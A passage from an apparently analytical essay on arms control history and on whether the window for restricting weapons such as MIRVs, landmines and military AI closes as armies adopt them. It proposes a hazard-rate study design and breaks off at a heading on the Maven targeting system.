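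Most of the successful rules were also simple. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that an early rule should describe what a weapon is intended to do, as the laser protocol does, because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details. The history of explosive bullets partly supports this. The 1868 ban applied to explosive projectiles under 400 grams, a convenient limit at the time, but the rule that survives as customary law bans the use of bullets that explode inside people.

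The most important difference with autonomous drones is probably that armies have no equal substitute for them. Armies can keep using drones with human pilots, but jamming stops these more easily. As long as that is true, banning autonomous drones would be closer to banning aircraft in 1907 than to banning blinding lasers. Piloted drones that are better protected against jamming or controlled through a cable could make a ban easier to accept, even if armies had more autonomous drones by then.

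## Weapons restricted after armies had adopted them

Armies had already used most of the weapons that states later banned. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian review of past agreements, treats the ban on blinding lasers as a major exception and finds that states usually acted only after a weapon's harm had become clear in war. Adoption therefore doesn't always prevent restriction. But some late attempts failed, including one made two decades after governments had knowingly passed up an early opportunity.

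### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the 1960s, American engineers found a way to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The US Defense Department wanted them to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and adding them cost less than building more missiles.

Missiles with multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and have 333 left. The victim could still retaliate with missiles on submarines, so a real attack would have been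 less attractive than this example suggests, but each side had a new reason to fire before it lost its silos.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) dates the first American flight test of MIRVs to 16 August 1968. President Lyndon Johnson's government was then preparing for talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear missiles, and its instructions to the negotiators left a MIRV ban possible. Days after the test, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks didn't open until November 1969, under Richard Nixon. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on its land-based missiles seven times and had scheduled 21 more tests for the next year.

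The flight tests mattered because satellites and radar could detect them. Once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or three. A ban on testing therefore needed no inspectors, whereas a ban on deployment alone would have required inspections that the Soviet Union refused to allow. In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed a freeze by both countries, but Nixon wouldn't let him offer it to the Soviets.

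In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on producing and deploying them, but not on testing, without inspections. Each side left out the activity it most wanted to allow. Under the American proposal, the United States could have stockpiled warheads because it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviets hadn't begun testing and couldn't have developed any.

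The US Air Force declared its first ten MIRVed missiles ready in June 1970, according to Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin in the Stimson Center collection *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*. The 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement capped the number of missiles but did not restrict MIRVs. The Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs in 1974 or 1975 (accounts differ). By 1978 the United States had added about 5,000 warheads, roughly doubling its total, without enlarging its planned missile force.

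The American lead didn't last, and Soviet missiles were bigger. As a result, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

American officials had foreseen this. In June 1969 they calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles could eventually carry 3,200 warheads, and in July 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a memo on the danger. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Michael Krepon found this regret hard to reconcile with the memo's date and called Kissinger's accounts a bit disingenuous. The Senate had also warned Kissinger, according to the Los Angeles Times'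 *Kissinger the Revisionist*. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's harms too late to control it easily, but American officials knew about the danger of MIRVs in time and went ahead anyway.

The important change in 1970 was that the Americans finished testing MIRVs. Military dependence can't explain why the opportunity to restrict them ended that year, when only ten of the missiles were in service. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in the same Stimson Center collection, describe air force officers who preferred one big warhead to several small ones, and navy officers who feared that the new missiles would take money from shipbuilding. Civilians in the Defense Department had to push both services into accepting MIRVs.

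The American military came to depend on MIRVs after adopting them. The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but planners had found other uses for them. Arbatov and Dvorkin report that the American list of targets grew to about 16,000 sites by 1971 and 25,000 by early 1976. By then, a president who gave up MIRVs would have had to decide which targets to drop, whereas in 1968 he would have lost only a prototype.

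Autonomous weapons probably have no equivalent of the MIRV flight test, which other countries could observe, because an army can test targeting software in a simulation that no satellite can see. If so, a ban may be hardly any easier to verify before the weapons are fielded than after. The history of MIRVs supports an early ban only where early activity is visible.

### Whether the superpowers would have agreed

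Some of the people involved doubted that a deal was ever possible. William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, regretted the decision on MIRVs but didn't think Nixon could have pushed both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets. Krepon quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). Kissinger wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983) that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, and that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the growing Soviet missile force.

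Green and Long argue more broadly that successive presidents wanted MIRVs and more accurate missiles because they feared that the nuclear balance would otherwise shift in Moscow's favour and that allies would lose confidence in American protection. Domestic politics more often slowed these programmes than sped them up. If they are right, rivalry might have prevented a ban in 1968 as easily as in 1972. But most of their evidence comes from the Nixon government and its successors, so it is a weaker guide to what Johnson would have accepted.

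Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told the National Security Archive in an interview that a ban on MIRVs was barely possible when the talks were first due to start, very difficult by 1970 and virtually impossible after that. By 1970 a ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind. If the agreement had later broken down, the United States could have deployed MIRVs immediately, while the Soviet Union would still have had to develop them.

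Some evidence suggests that Moscow might have accepted this. An American delegate told WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have left the Soviet Union behind. He also said the delegation had asked Washington for permission to add a ban on production, which would have closed the most obvious loophole in the American offer, but Washington refused. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the offer to fail. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking with him about how clever it was to suggest "banning something you don't have and we already do".

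Recollections of what a government would have done are weak evidence, especially from officials who never had to make the decision. Garthoff accepted that Moscow hadn't decided and that "we'll never know". Still, Kissinger's claim that the Soviets weren't interested is hard to reconcile with his efforts to stop American delegates from finding out whether they were.

The objection that nobody could have verified a ban is less convincing, because Kissinger's own scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy both thought US intelligence could monitor one without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, complained that a moratorium "implies trust". McCloy also told Nixon in June 1970 that he doubted the two countries could negotiate a MIRV ban later if they left it out now. Because he made this prediction before the outcome was known, it is better evidence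 for a closing window than Kissinger's regret.

There is a strong case that the window for verifying a ban on MIRVs was short. The United States and the Soviet Union could have checked each other's compliance from a distance only until about the middle of 1970. It is less certain that politics allowed a ban even before then. The two countries might well have refused one at any time, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia and a change of American president used up most of the period in which they could have tried.

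### The MIRV ban of 1993

In January 1993, more than twenty years after the first MIRVs entered service, the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to remove them from land-based missiles, even though both countries used them heavily. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*, each side would cut its deployed long-range warheads to 3,500 at most and could keep up to 1,750 on submarines, where MIRVs remained legal. The Cold War had ended, and Arbatov and Dvorkin say both countries had come to recognise that MIRVs on land made a first strike more tempting.

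START II never took effect. The United States ratified it in 1996 and Russia in 2000, but the Russian parliament attached conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, the United States also had to approve an extension of the deadlines and some agreements on missile defence, and Congress never voted on the whole package. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences on 13 June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. In a statement that the Acronym Institute published, Russia blamed the United States for refusing to ratify START II. The Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996, but the United States had not ratified the later agreements.

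Russia's dependence on land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) probably made it readier to abandon the ban on them. A replacement treaty in 2002 dropped the ban, and the Arms Control Association noted that Russia could now keep its ageing SS-18 missiles for longer, which was cheaper than building enough new single-warhead missiles. The ban would have cost the United States much less, because it had more of its warheads at sea. It reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each without a ban, finishing in 2014.

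No treaty now limits either arsenal. New START, which The Moscow Times (2026) called the last agreement in the series, expired in February 2026.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States had about nine atomic bombs in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would run uranium mines and every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and its inspectors could enter any country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no state could veto punishment for violations. No other country had the bomb then, as Ford points out, and American forces had barely begun to plan around it.

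The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. It wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before the controls began, and it wanted to keep its veto. It was also developing its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The plan would have ended that work while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after disarming.

If adoption closes the window, June 1946 should have been one of the best times to restrict nuclear weapons. An advocate of early restriction could answer that the window had already closed ten months earlier at Hiroshima, when everyone saw what the bomb could do. That may be right, but it would mean that two bombs were enough to close the window, long before any country had integrated nuclear weapons into its forces, and that the cause was their military value rather than adoption.

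In both this plan and the American offer on MIRVs in 1970, the leading country proposed stopping at a point where it would still be ahead, and the country behind preferred to catch up.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In November 1969, Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking Moscow for anything in return. The United States had stockpiled them since the 1950s, but its forces hardly relied on them. Officials thought them slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them as a deterrent. That same month, Nixon's negotiators opened the SALT talks under orders not to raise MIRVs. The expected military value of the two weapons explains these opposite decisions better than how long the armed forces had possessed them.

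States banned biological weapons altogether in 1972, in a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax that escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Ford says that Russia still has an illegal programme and that the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian institutes over it in August 2020.

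The restriction on biological weapons has held in the sense that no country openly defends having them. But it did little to restrain the one major power that wanted them. The United States accepted a treaty it couldn't verify because it didn't expect biological weapons to decide a war. It would be much less likely to accept such a treaty for an autonomous weapon that might decide one.

Chemical weapons were far better established when states first restricted them. By 1918 the main armies had specialist gas units, fired gas shells routinely and issued masks to their soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession. Many states reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first, and they kept their stocks in case someone else did.

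The restriction on gas worked fairly well between armies that could retaliate. Ford finds it notable that countries that respected few other limits in the Second World War did not use gas, although Japan did use it in China. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The attackers in these wars had little reason to fear gas in return, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's argument that fear of enemy reprisals, rather than international condemnation, restrains armies during a war.

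States finally banned possession of chemical weapons in 1993. By then, soldiers had better protective equipment, the old stocks were dangerous to store, and the two superpowers had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. With the Cold War over, governments were also more willing to let inspectors into chemical plants. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023, after missing its deadlines.

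Undeclared weapons remain a problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to carry out chemical attacks, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Even so, armies have given up tens of thousands of tonnes of a weapon they once used every day. They stopped using it against their strongest enemies long before they were ready to destroy it, so a rule on use may be achievable while a ban on possession is still out of reach. Such a rule depends on whether each side can tell when the other has broken it.

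### Intermediate-range missiles

In 1976, the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither country have any land-based missiles of this kind. Moscow refused because it would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy any. The United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe in late 1983 to counter the SS-20.

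In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted a very similar deal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the treaty eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles, ballistic and cruise alike, that could fly at least 300 miles but no more than 3,400. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

American deployment may have made this late restriction easier to reach. The new missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and Moscow could now remove that threat by disarming. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, also wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race. Krepon gives much of the credit to Gorbachev's and Reagan's willingness to reject conventional thinking about nuclear weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody knows what Gorbachev would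 have offered if there had been no American missiles to remove.

Building weapons to trade them away is risky. American officials defended MIRVs partly as something to bargain with later. Arms Control Wonk calls this excuse "risible" because neither side gave anything up during the SALT talks. The United States ended up facing thousands of Soviet warheads that a ban might have prevented.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both planned operations around their intermediate-range missiles, but they could hit the same targets with longer-range missiles or with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the INF Treaty didn't cover. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. Ford says Russia deployed several battalions of these missiles.

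American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. Ford describes a similar problem in the naval talks of 1927, when Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruiser limits, partly because both worried about Japan. A restriction between two rivals can become harder to keep when a third country arms, even if neither rival has become more dependent on the weapon.

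### Landmines and cluster munitions

Armies have used landmines since the American Civil War, and by the twentieth century they were a common and cheap way to protect ground against attack. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how Sweden and other small states tried to prohibit anti-personnel mines in the 1970s. The major powers replied that the harm came from guerrillas and less professional armies, and some states argued that self-destructing mines would solve the problem. The result was a weak 1980 agreement that restricted where armies could lay mines.

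By the mid-1990s campaigners had much better evidence of what mines did to civilians, partly because aid organisations had gained access to places where the United States had fought in the Vietnam War. Campaigners also recruited retired military leaders to say that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Erickson gives most weight to the end of the Cold War. For a few years nobody knew which threats or countries would dominate world politics, which gave small states and campaign groups room to set the agenda.

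When talks on landmines that required consensus failed in 1996, Canada invited the states that wanted a ban to negotiate separately. They refused to make exceptions for the United States, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States and Russia had attended only as observers, and China had stayed away. Erickson found that many of the powerful states that refused to join had still generally complied, and thinks they didn't try harder to stop the treaty because mines weren't very important to them.

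The ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008, again without those three powers. It permits some newer weapons that scatter fewer than ten explosives, as long as each one can find its own target and disarm itself if it fails. This exemption narrowed the ban but made it easier to accept for countries that could afford the newer weapons, since they had less to give up.

Both treaties have recently lost members that border Russia. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Under the landmine treaty, Ukraine can't withdraw while it is at war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations. The landmine treaty still has about 160 parties and the cluster munitions treaty about 110.

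The five countries that left the landmine treaty did so because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to value mines more, and because Russia had never accepted the ban. An earlier treaty would have faced the same difficulty. None of the five depended on mines. Finland had destroyed about a million of them by 2015 and had defended its long border without them for a decade.

The withdrawals also weaken Project Ploughshares' suggestion, in its 2021 review, that negotiating a ban can lower the value states see in a weapon. That may have happened in most member states, which have stayed, but it didn't last in countries that had new reason to fear an invasion.

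### What made late restriction possible

The table compares how far armed forces relied on each weapon with what they could use instead.

| Weapon | In service from | Reliance when states tried to restrict it | What they could still use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | 1945 | Slight | Nothing comparable | The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan |
| MIRVs on land | 1970 | Heavy, especially in Russia | MIRVs on submarines and single-warhead missiles | Ban signed in 1993 but never in force |
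| Biological weapons | 1950s in the United States | Slight | Nuclear and conventional weapons | The 1972 ban survives, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | Large stocks, mostly held for retaliation | Conventional explosives | Bans of 1925 and 1993 survive, with violations |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Late 1950s (the SS-20 from 1976) | Moderate | Missiles at sea, in the air and with longer ranges | The 1987 ban ended in 2019 |
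| Landmines | 1860s | Wide use, but limited strategic value | Anti-vehicle mines and artillery | The 1997 ban survives, but five members have left |
| Cluster munitions | 1940s | Wide use | Newer munitions and ordinary shells | The 2008 ban survives, but one member has left |

How much armies relied on a weapon doesn't reliably predict whether a restriction on it succeeded. The restriction on the newest and scarcest weapon, the atomic bomb, failed completely. By contrast, the leading navies had built their fleets and war plans around battleships by 1921, yet at a conference in Washington that winter they agreed to halt new construction and fix the relative sizes of their fleets. Scharre and Lamberth think the main motive was to avoid an expensive arms race. The limits lasted until Japan abandoned the system in 1936. It probably helped that the agreement was a cap, so each navy could keep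 many of its ships.

Substitutes seem to matter more, since in every case where a ban took effect, armed forces had another way to do most of what the banned weapon did. But governments can change their minds about whether a substitute is good enough. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012 thinking it could manage with artillery and other defences, but by 2025 it had decided it could not. A restriction imposed after armies had adopted autonomous drones would be similarly fragile if it relied on armies being satisfied with piloted ones.

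Reciprocal limits worked best when both rivals had the weapon. The offers of 1946 and 1970 came from a country that was ahead, and they failed. The treaties of 1987 and 1993 came when both sides had weapons to destroy. These are only four cases, and relations between Washington and Moscow were also much better in the later two. If the pattern is real, though, an agreement on military AI might be harder to reach while one country has a clear lead than after its rivals have caught up. By then, all of them would have more to dismantle.

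The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions could be strong and quickly negotiated because the main users stayed out, so nobody had to satisfy the United States or Russia. But this also meant that Finland and Poland had given up mines while Russia, the neighbour they feared most, had not. If Russia also stayed outside the treaty on autonomous weapons that Wan and colleagues propose, the states on its border would again have to choose whether to give up weapons that Russia could keep.

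## Whether the length of the window can be measured

If growing reliance on a weapon closes the window for restricting it, restrictions should become less likely the longer the weapon has been in service. A first step is to compare when weapons were fielded with when they were restricted. In the table, fielding means the year an armed force first issued the weapon or used it in war, and a restriction is dated to the year states agreed to it, even if it took effect later. A negative number means the restriction came first.

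| Weapon | First fielded | First limit on use | Ban on possession | Did the main users join? | Did it hold? | Years from fielding to first restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets | About 1863 | 1868 | None | Yes, for wars among themselves | Largely | About 5 |
| Expanding bullets | About 1896 | 1899 | None | Britain in 1907, the United States never | Yes | About 3 |
| Bombing from the air | 1911 | 1899 | None | Most, but not Britain | No, it expired in 1905 | −12 |
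| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899 (shells), 1925 (all gas) | 1993 | Most | The 1899 rule failed, the later ones mostly held | −16 or 10 |
| Biological weapons | 1950s (United States) | 1925 | 1972 | Yes | Mostly, but the Soviet Union cheated | About −30 |
| Weather modification | 1967 | 1977 | None | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Blinding lasers | Never | 1995 | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Never | 1967 (placement) | None | Yes | Yes | None |
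| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Never | 1971 (placement) | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Atomic bombs | 1945 | 2017 | 2017 | No | Not among nuclear powers | 72 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 1970 | None | 1993 | They signed, but it never took effect | No | 23 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Late 1950s | None | 1987 | Yes | Until 2019 | About 30 |
| Landmines | 1860s | 1980 | 1997 | Only the 1980 limits | The 1980 limits failed, the ban mostly held | About 115 |
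| Cluster munitions | 1940s | 2008 | 2008 | No | Mostly, among members | About 65 |

Armies fielded eleven of these weapons. The restrictions on those eleven came between about 30 years before fielding and about 115 years after it, with a median of ten years after. Five came more than twenty years after fielding, so the median isn't the length of a window. The United States and Russia also agreed to give up chemical weapons 78 years after armies first used gas successfully. States evidently don't stop restricting weapons after a fixed number of years. Restrictions could still become less likely with time, but a list of restricted weapons isn't enough to tell whether they do.

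Several of the gaps also depend on what counts as the weapon, so a researcher could make the window look short or long by choosing the definition. The gap for intermediate-range missiles shrinks from about 30 years to 11 if the count starts with the Soviet SS-20. Soldiers had fired soft lead bullets, which flatten in the body, for centuries before Britain made its expanding ones. The row on biological weapons is based on the American stockpile, although Japan had used such weapons in China earlier. Vaynman and Volpe date modern metal warships from HMS *Devastation* in 1869, which puts the naval limits of 1922 at 53 years. Counting from the construction of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905 gives 17 years.

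Recent weapons can't yet have long gaps between fielding and restriction. A weapon first fielded in 2000 can appear in a table like this one only if states restricted it within 26 years. Governments will therefore seem to act faster on new weapons than on old ones, even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

However, early weapons bans prohibited only use in war, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, while later ones also prohibited possession. States banned possession of gas 68 years after they banned its use, and for biological weapons the gap was 47 years. For landmines, 17 years separated the first limits on use from the ban on possession, and the cluster munitions treaty banned both at once. Some of the delay before the 1993 chemical weapons treaty may therefore be due to when diplomats began writing possession bans, and have little to do with how much armies relied on gas.

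### The chance of a restriction in each year

Statisticians would approach this question with a hazard rate, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. Among weapons that have been in service for ten years without a restriction, the hazard rate for the eleventh year is the share that states restrict during that year. Each later year's count includes only the weapons that are still unrestricted. A closing window means that this share falls the longer weapons have been in service.

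In an invented example, armies field 125 weapons and researchers follow them for three decades. The chance of restriction stays the same in one version of history and falls in the other.

| Decade after fielding | Steady chance: unrestricted at start | Steady chance: restricted | Falling chance: unrestricted at start | Falling chance: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 125 | 25 (20%) | 125 | 25 (20%) |
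| Second | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Third | 80 | 16 (20%) | 90 | 3 (3%) |

The number of new restrictions falls in both versions. With a steady chance, it falls only because fewer unrestricted weapons are left. A historian with records of the restricted weapons alone would see 25, then 20, then 16, and might wrongly conclude that a window was closing. (A steady 20% per decade is about 2.2% per year.)

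Even in the second version the chance doesn't reach zero, so the length of the window depends on the cut-off chosen. The window closes in the second decade if the cut-off is half the starting chance, but is still open in the third if the cut-off is a tenth.

Detecting a decline like this requires a large sample of weapons. A researcher would need about 200 unrestricted weapons at the start of each decade to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the probability of restriction from 20% to 10%, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Even a fall from 20% to 2% would require about 50. The historical table has eleven fielded weapons, all included because states restricted them or at least signed a ban.

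### What the existing datasets contain

Wan and colleagues, who made the claim about a closing window for military AI, sorted their 128 agreements by level of oversight: independent inspection, self-reporting, consultation or, for nearly 40% of them, none. Their essay doesn't give the dates when weapons were fielded, so it doesn't test whether restrictions become less likely as armies adopt a weapon.

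The essay's heading for this finding refers to 40% of "regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, and one weapon can have many agreements. The United States and Russia, for instance, negotiated five successive agreements just to limit the numbers of their long-range nuclear weapons and launchers. Counting each one as a separate case would give the nuclear rivalry between two countries a large influence on the result.

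The agreements come from a database that the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala first released in June 2024 and extended a year later. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the database's four datasets, one of which covers weapons and facilities. Researchers could add fielding dates to that dataset, but they still couldn't calculate a hazard rate, because they would have no record of weapons that were never the subject of an agreement.

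Data on failed proposals would fill part of the gap. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force, which would help separate the proposals that failed from those that succeeded. It wouldn't include weapons that nobody proposed to restrict, perhaps because everyone thought the attempt hopeless, and those weapons matter most if adoption discourages people from proposing limits.

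Scharre and Lamberth, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised 44 attempts at arms control. These range from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions, and include informal restraint as well as treaties. For each attempt, they give the year, the type of limit, the motive and a verdict on whether it succeeded. The following tally groups their verdicts.

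| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 24 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Worked for a time, then collapsed | 3 |
| Mixed or partial success | 5 |
| Unknown | 3 |

The summary does not record whether each weapon had already been fielded, but its entries allow a rough comparison. Nine seem to concern weapons that armies had not yet fielded, or had not yet put in the place that the rule protected: gas shells, bombing from balloons, air attacks on undefended cities, weapons in Antarctica, in orbit, on the moon and on the seabed, neutron bombs, and blinding lasers. Six of the nine attempts succeeded (67%), compared with 18 of the other 32 with a known outcome (56%). Early restriction therefore succeeded slightly more often, but the gap would disappear if one of the six successes were judged a failure.

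These verdicts also concern whether a restriction worked, while the window is about whether states adopt one at all. Where the list has two rules on the same weapon, the later one sometimes worked better, as with gas and landmines. But attempts to restrict submarines failed from 1899 to the Second World War.

A stricter standard for success could produce different totals from the same history. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on biological and chemical weapons as generally successful, with exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that annual State Department reports have raised concerns about Russian compliance with both. Counting both bans as failures because a major power may be violating them would reduce the number of successes from 24 to 22.

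Vaynman and Volpe's data come closer to what is needed to estimate a hazard rate, because they include some technologies that states never agreed to limit. Their codebook also includes a "debut date", when a technology first became available as an operational weapon, as distinct from when it was researched or tested. For example, they date machine guns to 1885, cruise missiles to 1944 and drones to 1982. A researcher could count the years each technology went without an agreement after its debut.

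The 24 categories are too broad to measure the window for a single weapon. Landmines belong to conventional explosives, which Vaynman and Volpe date from 1847, when chemists developed nitroglycerin. Counting from that year, states banned landmines after 150 years. But nitroglycerin's early use was in excavation, so 1847 isn't a military fielding date.

The case of drones has a different problem. States reached an agreement only five years after their debut, but it restricted drones only weakly. Under that agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, members limit exports of certain missiles and drones. It isn't legally binding, and it didn't stop any member from building drones for its own forces.

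Of the measures in these datasets, Vaynman and Volpe's score for how widely armed forces use a technology comes closest to measuring how embedded it is. But the score can only be high or low, and it covers a whole period. Drones score high for 1982 to 2020, although armies went from using them mainly for surveillance to using them for attacks around the world. A study of the window would need a score that could change from year to year.

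### Why the chance could fall anyway

Even with complete data, a falling hazard rate wouldn't prove that adoption closes the window. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that armies field 200 weapons. Half are nearly useless, and states have an 80% chance of restricting each of them in any decade. The other half are valuable, and the chance for each is 10%. In the first decade states restrict 80 useless weapons and 10 valuable ones, or 45% of the total. That leaves 20 useless and 90 valuable weapons. In the second decade they restrict 16 and 9, or 23%, even though the chance of restricting any given weapon hasn't changed.

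The overall chance of restriction has fallen by about half because the easily restricted weapons are gone, although no individual weapon has become harder to restrict. People who think military value matters more than timing would therefore predict much the same curve as people who believe in a closing window. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare weapons of similar value at different stages of adoption.

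Such a comparison would also address Watts's concern that early bans may succeed mainly because few armies wanted the weapons. But a weapon's usefulness is hard to score fairly. A researcher who scores it after the ban already knows that armies managed without the weapon, so the score partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain. Assessments that defence ministries wrote before the talks would be better evidence, where they survive.

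The level of rivalry can also matter more than how widely a weapon has been adopted. Firearms reached Japan in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the 1592 invasion of Korea. After Tokugawa Ieyasu unified the country in 1603, his government made gunsmiths move to one city, controlled their orders and paid them whether they worked or not. Scharre and Lamberth report that in the following two centuries the government ordered only 250 to 300 small guns every other year. The restriction began about sixty years after guns arrived and lasted some 250 years.

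Henry VIII of England tried a milder limit in 1523, forbidding anyone who earned less than £100 a year from owning a gun. He dropped it in 1543, when he went to war with France, and allowed any male aged 16 or over to have a gun. Japan had no comparable foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853. The two policies also had different aims, but the contrast suggests that a government without dangerous rivals can give up a weapon its soldiers already know how to use.

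Negotiations can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weapon. According to War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, talks on inspections for biological weapons broke down partly over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. A dataset might record only that states had wide civilian uses for biotechnology and no inspection agreement, which could lead researchers to blame the technology alone.

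The prospect of a ban can also keep adoption low, which makes it harder to measure how adoption affects the chance of a ban. For example, campaigners helped persuade the United States to cancel its blinding laser programme before states agreed on the 1995 ban. In a dataset, this would look like a case where low adoption made the ban possible.

The result also depends a good deal on which treaties count. Davis (2016), in *Arms control and disarmament agreements*, points to a database of parties and signatories kept by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Researchers could use it to check whether the main users of a weapon joined a treaty. Five weapons in the historical table were first restricted more than twenty years after fielding. If a restriction counts only when the main users accept it and it takes effect, just two of the five remain, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles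 and the 1980 limits on landmines, which failed. The record then looks more like a closing window, although the ban on possessing chemical weapons is still a strong late exception.

This record is enough to reject a fixed deadline, but not to determine whether the chance of restriction halves in twenty years, falls more slowly or doesn't fall at all. It also provides no basis for saying that governments have five or ten years left to restrict military AI.

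### A study that would do better

A better study would draw its list of weapons from procurement records and military handbooks, so that it included weapons nobody tried to restrict. It would also define each weapon narrowly, treating landmines separately from other explosives.

Researchers should measure the window from the first successful test. Measuring from fielding would leave out blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit, which are among the best examples of early restriction. Starting at the test would also let researchers compare the chance of restriction before and after fielding. They would need to exclude weapons that became obsolete. Airships, for example, had lost most of their value as weapons by the 1950s, and Vaynman and Volpe note that this left little to limit.

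For each year, the researchers would record how many units had the weapon and other markers of adoption, such as a permanent budget line. They would also record what rivals possessed and what officials at the time expected the weapon to achieve. The people coding adoption shouldn't know whether a restriction followed, because knowing could influence the dates they choose. The researchers should treat limits on use, bans on possession, and treaties that the main users rejected as separate outcomes.

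Such a study might cover a few hundred weapons, but states have restricted so few that it could probably detect only a large effect. It would also be expensive, because many older records are in military archives and some are still secret.

Researchers could start recording the same markers for autonomous weapons now, before anyone knows whether a treaty will follow. They could also publish in advance which marker they would treat as the closing of the window. This would stop anyone from picking the date afterwards to fit the outcome, though one weapon can't establish a general rule.

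## How fast armed forces are adopting AI, and how fast treaty talks are moving

Some of the information needed for a study of military adoption is already public for Maven, the American system for sorting intelligence and finding targets, including rough dates for the stages of its adoption. Over the same years, diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to draft an agreement.

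The two timelines don't cover quite the same technology. Maven only recommends targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect it. But the figures on Maven are much better than any on autonomous drones, and both can use similar object-recognition software.

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

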